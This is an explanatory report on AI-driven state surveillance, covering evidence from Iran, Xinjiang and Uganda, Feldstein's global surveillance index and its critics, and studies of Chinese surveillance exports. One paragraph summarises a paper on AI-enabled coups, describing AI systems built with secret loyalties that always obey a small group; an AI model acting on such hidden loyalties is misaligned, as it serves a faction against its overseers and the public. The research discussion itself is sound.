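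Research on older forms of surveillance gives another reason for doubt. In *Secret Police Organizations and State Repression*, Mehrl and Choulis (2023) compared non-democratic countries after the Second World War and found more physical repression in those with secret police, though one might expect good intelligence to make repression more selective and so less violent. The link was strongest where the agency was new and had to build a fearsome reputation, or where it competed with several rival agencies. There was no such link for long-established agencies or for those without rivals. An agency has to prove that it is useful, and one way is to keep finding enemies. Software that produces a steady supply of suspects would make that easier.

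### Iran

Iran's experience suggests that AI surveillance does not make force unnecessary. After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the compulsory dress code. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that women continued to defy the rules in public. In January 2026, millions of people protested across all 31 provinces, in the largest protests since the 1979 revolution. The government used live ammunition and foreign Shia militias to put them down.

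Anastasopoulos and Lian say more than 30,000 people may have died. That figure is very uncertain because the government responsible for the killing also controls access to the evidence. But even a tenth as many deaths would have required a great many armed people willing to fire on crowds.

The uprising doesn't refute Feldstein's argument about prevention, because the cameras were there to enforce a dress code and he never claimed that surveillance stops every protest. Iran also had other digital tools. Frantz and colleagues rank it among the more digitally repressive dictatorships, yet it faced protests every year from 2000 to 2017. It cut off the internet nationwide during protests in November 2019. These tools may have discouraged some individuals, but the government could not have survived January 2026 without its gunmen.

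Foreign militias may be more willing than local conscripts to shoot at a crowd. Anastasopoulos and Lian don't say that this was why Iran used them, but if it was, the government still worried about whether its own forces would obey, even after years of digital surveillance.

### Whether rulers can trust the machines' operators

The loyalty claim is the hardest to test because rulers don't disclose their doubts about their officers, and coups have become too rare to provide many cases. Xu suggests that digital surveillance probably makes dictators less dependent on the military and so less likely to be overthrown by it, but leaves this for future research. The county spending figures can't be used to test the claim because they exclude the army and the armed police.

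The claim is plausible because a ruler who stops protests early can manage with a smaller force. AI may also help the ruler supervise the people who remain. Frantz and colleagues cite research showing that Chinese censors often leave complaints about local corruption online so that the central government can see how local officials behave. With software to process these complaints, the government could monitor many more officials.

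Automation also makes a ruler depend on the engineers who maintain the system, the companies that supply it, and the officials who decide whose names go on the watch list. They don't command troops, but an engineer could delete a name, leak the database or switch off the cameras during a protest. A ruler may find these people harder to control than ordinary policemen. Rulers usually prefer loyal, mediocre subordinates, but Mehrl and Choulis point out that this approach relies on people with few other prospects. It won't help much with skilled programmers, who can usually find another job.

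Another problem is that some officials distort the data they supply. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) argues that machine learning can't solve this, because the cause is political, and may make it worse. If police arrest more people from one group, a system trained on the arrests will direct them back to the same group, and an autocracy has few independent critics who could point out the mistake. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that companies have reason to overstate their products' reliability. A ruler can therefore get a false picture of the country even if nobody has sabotaged the system.

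An agency that runs such a system also gains power over the ruler. Mehrl and Choulis note that secret police operate in secret and are hard to supervise, and that the ruler relies on them to learn how serious threats are. The police can exaggerate the danger to protect their budget. Putting a whole country's surveillance on one platform could increase this dependence, although a ruler with separate access to the data could check the agency's reports against it.

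In Xinjiang, Moscow and Tehran, software could identify a person, but people still carried out the detentions and the shooting. The ruler therefore still faces the principal-agent problem whenever prevention fails and soldiers have to confront a crowd.

People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers and civil servants, any of whom might refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that more capable AI could remove this constraint. If AI systems could do these people's work, a leader could replace them with machines that always obey. They also worry that developers could build secret loyalties into AI systems, or that a few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves.

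Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar go well beyond Feldstein, who wrote about governments already in power. They are concerned with a small group taking power, possibly in a democracy, and with machines that would enforce as well as watch. Their scenario needs far more capable technology than anything in the 2019 article. It would also create a new loyalty problem, because a ruler who had dismissed the soldiers would depend entirely on whoever built and trained the machines.

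## How AI surveillance spreads between countries

Feldstein expected governments to copy the first users of AI surveillance once they saw it work. In January 2019 he had only scattered examples, such as the facial recognition deals in Malaysia and Zimbabwe. That September he published a country-by-country count, the AI Global Surveillance (AIGS) Index, in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019).

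### How Feldstein built the index

The index covers 176 countries and leaves out those with fewer than 250,000 people. For each country, it records whether there is documented AI surveillance and, if so, which of three types the government uses. The types are safe cities, which have city-wide networks of cameras and sensors linked to a police command centre; facial recognition; and smart policing, which uses data analysis to guide investigations or predict crime.

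One full-time researcher and some volunteers searched news articles, company documents, academic work and reports by campaign groups, in English and other languages. They ranked their sources in three tiers:

1. Leading international outlets, such as the New York Times and the Economist.
2. Major national media.
3. Blogs, web articles and other weaker sources, which they used only when several sources agreed.

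Most of the sources date from 2017 to 2019. Feldstein left out eight countries, including Belarus, Azerbaijan and Hungary, because the evidence for them was only circumstantial.

Each entry is a yes or no. Feldstein did not score how heavily a government used the technology, whether the use was legal, or whether it harmed anyone. He thought outsiders knew too little to score intensity of use without introducing their own biases.

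### What the 2019 index found

At least 75 of the 176 countries were using AI surveillance. Of these, 56 had safe city systems, 64 had facial recognition and 52 had smart policing. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries, and Huawei alone supplied 50. American companies supplied 32, led by IBM with 11. Japan's NEC supplied 14, the most of any company from outside China and the United States.

Feldstein found that AI surveillance was most common in advanced democracies, where 51% of countries had it, compared with 41% of weak democracies, 41% of milder autocracies and 37% of closed autocracies. Military spending was a better predictor than type of government. Forty of the 50 biggest military spenders (80%) had the technology, compared with 35 of the other 126 countries (28%). Big military spenders also tend to have large economies and advanced industries, so this doesn't show that military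 spending itself leads to AI surveillance.

These results changed part of Feldstein's argument. He now called regime type "a poor predictor" of which countries would adopt AI surveillance, though he still thought autocracies were more likely to abuse it. He also questioned the common view that China was exporting "authoritarian tech" to like-minded governments. He saw some truth in it, because countries such as Zimbabwe and Venezuela might not have obtained the technology elsewhere. But Chinese companies were selling to liberal democracies as much as to autocracies, and Western companies were selling to repressive governments. Saudi Arabia had safe cities from Huawei, surveillance systems from Britain's BAE and facial recognition cameras from NEC. In the same paper, Feldstein still repeated his earlier claims about cost and disloyal security forces.

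China's government helps its companies sell surveillance equipment abroad. Feldstein found that the equipment often came with subsidised loans, and that countries such as Laos and Uganda might not have been able to buy it otherwise. It is less clear that Beijing was pursuing a political plan. An official in Thailand's interior ministry told him that "China hasn't offered any AI" and that the Thais had to ask for it.

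Later research also points to local demand as a major factor. *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (Greitens, 2020) found that countries with high crime rates, as well as those strategically important to China, were more likely to adopt Chinese surveillance platforms. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) describes how officials in Kenya, South Africa and Uganda sought out Chinese suppliers for their own purposes. The International Republican Institute's *The Global Expansion of PRC Surveillance Technology* concludes that China does not appear to have a unified strategy for exporting digital repression.

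### What a yes-or-no count can't test

The index shows where the technology has gone, but it can't be used to test whether AI strengthens repression. It counts both France and China as having AI surveillance. In France, Huawei had given the town of Valenciennes a showcase set of cameras with software to detect unusual movements. In Xinjiang, China had the system that helps police decide whom to detain. Because the index treats these two countries alike, it can't show whether countries with more AI surveillance are more repressive.

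Some of the gap between democracies and autocracies, 51% against 37%, may also reflect how easy the systems were to find, because the researchers relied on public documents and democracies usually have freer newspapers and more open procurement. To test Feldstein's argument, a researcher would need to know how much technology each government had, when it arrived, and how repression changed afterwards compared with similar countries that didn't get it.

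### IPVM's critique

IPVM, a publication that covers the video surveillance industry, found some errors that overstate how common AI surveillance is and others that understate it. According to IPVM's *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, some of the sources described ordinary cameras, which inflates the count. For example, two case studies from 2009, about the camera maker Axis in China and South Korea, involved simple equipment with no AI.

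IPVM also thought Feldstein had badly understated how widely AI cameras were available. Hikvision, a Chinese manufacturer, was selling them in virtually every country, and the same facial recognition model it supplied in Xinjiang was on sale online in the United States. IPVM thought Huawei ranked so high largely because it had publicised its safe city projects better.

The most serious mistakes were in the lists of "key companies" for each country. The entry for China named Axis, which had a negligible presence there, but left out Megvii, a Chinese facial recognition company that did 95% of its business in the country. The American entry left out BriefCam, which IPVM described as the most common AI service among US police departments.

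Feldstein replied that he was counting government use at scale, not everything on sale. A thousand facial recognition cameras linked to a command centre mattered much more to him than a few that a police department had bought. He also pointed out that the index covers policing software as well as video.

IPVM had objected to a Canadian source about detecting leaks in water pipes. Feldstein explained that he kept such "smart city" material in his source library but did not count it as surveillance, and he relabelled it to make this clear. He removed a shopping mall's test of facial recognition from the database, agreeing that it did not belong there. He also corrected the entries based on ordinary Axis cameras.

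Feldstein's distinction between sale and use answers the point about Hikvision well. The count of countries is also fairly robust, since a country needs only one sound source to stay on the list. The company rankings are much less reliable. "Huawei supplied 50 countries" is best read as meaning that researchers documented a Huawei system in 50 countries, which is weak evidence of Huawei's market share.

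### The 2022 update

Feldstein released a new version in June 2022 as *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*. It found AI surveillance in 97 of 179 countries and added social media surveillance as a fourth category.

| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries covered | 176 | 179 |
| Countries with AI surveillance | 75 | 97 |
| Safe cities | 56 | 64 |
| Facial recognition | 64 | 78 |
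| Smart policing | 52 | 69 |
| Social media surveillance | not counted | 38 |

Not all of the rise from 75 to 97 countries reflects growth in AI surveillance. The new category could add countries that had no other documented system, and the researchers had three more years of news to search. The update also covers "big data" surveillance and explicitly excludes private spaces and automated border gates at airports. All three original categories grew, so some of the increase is probably real, but better reporting would also have raised their counts.

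In 2019, Feldstein compared his findings with another organisation's report from the year before. The report had found Chinese AI surveillance in 18 of 65 countries, and he found it in 47 of them. Much of the increase probably came from a more thorough search.

Feldstein reports in his 2022 essay *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* that 52 of the 97 countries in the update were democracies. The June 2022 release appears to be the latest, though the Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology* page still presents the 2019 edition. Economists have since used the index's sources to build a more detailed record of who buys from whom.

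### Who buys from China, and when

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), by the same economists as *AI-tocracy*, builds on Feldstein's source library. The economists checked the library's 1,300 citations and confirmed that 313 referred to an international AI deal. They then searched the websites and news coverage of the companies involved, and of nearly 2,900 surveillance firms from a financial database. The resulting dataset covers 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with buyers in 136 countries. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, ahead of the United States with 215.

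A raw count of deals can mislead because rich countries buy more in general. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared trade in surveillance AI with trade in other advanced products, such as robots and genomic equipment, among the 100 largest economies. They classified buyers with Polity, a scale of how democratic a country is, and grouped autocracies with weak democracies.

China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, relative to its exports of other advanced technology. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 2 to 42 points. American exports showed no such pattern. Chinese aid did not explain China's pattern, since countries that received more aid were no more likely to buy.

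This finding and the index seem to conflict mostly because they measure different things. Feldstein's index recorded whether a country had AI surveillance from any supplier. Democracies often do, which is consistent with the trade data. Mature democracies made an average of 18.2 deals each, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. But autocracies and weak democracies bought more from China, with an average of 2.2 deals (about a quarter of their total) against 1.6 (less than a tenth) for mature democracies. Regime type is therefore a weak predictor of whether a government has AI surveillance, but a better predictor of whether it buys from China.

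The economists also found that in autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest raised the chance of a Chinese surveillance AI deal in the same year by 7 to 10 percentage points. The lowest of these estimates is statistically significant only at the 10% level, while the higher ones are significant at the usual 5% level. Unrest had no such effect in mature democracies or on purchases from the United States. Arms imports from China followed a similar pattern, but Chinese infrastructure investment did not, which suggests that these governments wanted tools of control in particular.

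Beraja and colleagues found no rise in purchases before the unrest, which they take as a sign that unrest causes governments to buy. This is plausible and matches their earlier finding about Chinese police departments. However, the data are annual, so they don't show whether the unrest or the purchases came first within a year. A government that had already decided to tighten control might provoke protests and order cameras in the same few months.

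Election quality also declined in countries that imported more Chinese AI during unrest. The economists do not claim that the technology caused the decline, and they suggest that the imports and the decline may both result from a government's decision to tighten control. One of their results supports this explanation, since elections also appeared to get worse in autocracies and weak democracies that bought American AI during unrest, although that estimate is less certain.

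They also report that one of 21 heavy importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 light importers. With so few cases, a gap that large in that direction would arise by chance about one time in nine.

### Whether imported systems work

Governments that buy surveillance equipment don't always use it effectively. Feldstein's 2022 essay covers 67 "swing states", countries that combine democratic and autocratic features. Forty-four had AI surveillance, but he found that the results had often been disappointing. Lahore, in Pakistan, installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, yet crime in the surrounding province of Punjab stayed level or rose over the next several years. A smart city project in Kenya had barely started after thirteen years of legal and logistical trouble. People he spoke to in the Philippines called their government's Chinese equipment "security theater", meant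 to intimidate but with little effect on public safety.

Most of these are failures to reduce crime or finish a project, and a system that does little about burglary might still help police follow an opposition leader. "Security theater" could even help an autocrat through its chilling effect. Feldstein's examples are better evidence against the suppliers' promises than against his own argument about repression. He quotes Greitens's judgement that rigorous evidence on the effects of Chinese platforms outside China was "thin to nonexistent".

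The best study since then is Carter and Carter's *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025). The two political scientists used records of 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth about $1.6 billion. For each country that received a sizeable project, they used data from countries without one to estimate how much digital repression it would otherwise have had. They then compared this estimate with expert ratings of the country's actual digital repression.

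In autocracies, Huawei projects led to more internet filtering, more shutdowns and more monitoring of social media. Each increase equaled about 20% to 25% of the average gap between autocracies and democracies on that measure. Arrests for online posts rose by about 10% of the gap. The effects took a year or two to appear, as one would expect if the equipment took time to install.

Carter and Carter found no clear effect in democracies, which they attribute to courts, a free press and active civil society. Costa Rica was the fourth-largest recipient. When its president quietly set up a unit that gathered confidential personal data, prosecutors raided the presidential offices, and he later disbanded the unit. The statistical evidence that democracies are safe is weaker than this example suggests, because for projects worth at least $1 million, the estimated rise in social media monitoring in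 democracies was about half that in autocracies, and the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Experts who see a large Chinese presence in a country might assume that repression has increased. Carter and Carter checked for this bias by testing whether Chinese aid and weapons led to higher repression ratings, and neither did. They also found that digital repression did not rise with the general spread of internet and telephone connections. Their conclusion that Huawei's role is distinctive goes a little too far, because they did not compare Huawei with rival suppliers, whose equipment might have had the same effect.

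The study is also only indirect evidence about AI. Communications made up about 90% of the projects by value, and many contracts were secret, so Carter and Carter could not separate safe cities from ordinary telephone networks. Website filtering, like shutdowns, doesn't require AI. Their data stop in 2017, before many of the deals in Feldstein's index and too early to cover newer exporters such as Geedge Networks, which sells a commercial version of China's internet censorship system, the Great Firewall. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026), from Vanderbilt's Institute of National Security, is about leaked Geedge files.

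Unlike the trade study, Carter and Carter's study found that autocracies were no more likely than democracies to receive Huawei projects once other factors were taken into account. Poorer and more populous countries received more projects, as did those that already had Chinese aid. The two studies probably reached different results because they looked at different products. Almost every government wants a cheap telephone network, but fewer want facial recognition.

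Imported surveillance technology can help even a government that lacks the skills to run it, as it did in Uganda, where the police relied on engineers from the Chinese company Huawei. In 2018 the police put spyware on the phone of Bobi Wine, a musician who had become the president's leading opponent. The engineers, who shared an office with the police, helped them intercept his encrypted messages and track his location.

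A 2026 report from the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, describes similar uses in 11 African countries, which have together spent at least $2 billion on Chinese smart city surveillance, according to Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). Governments frequently used the systems against political opponents and human rights activists, the South China Morning Post reports. The researchers found no compelling evidence that the systems reduced crime, according to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*. Their case studies are good evidence that governments use imported surveillance against critics, but can't show how much repression there would have been without it.
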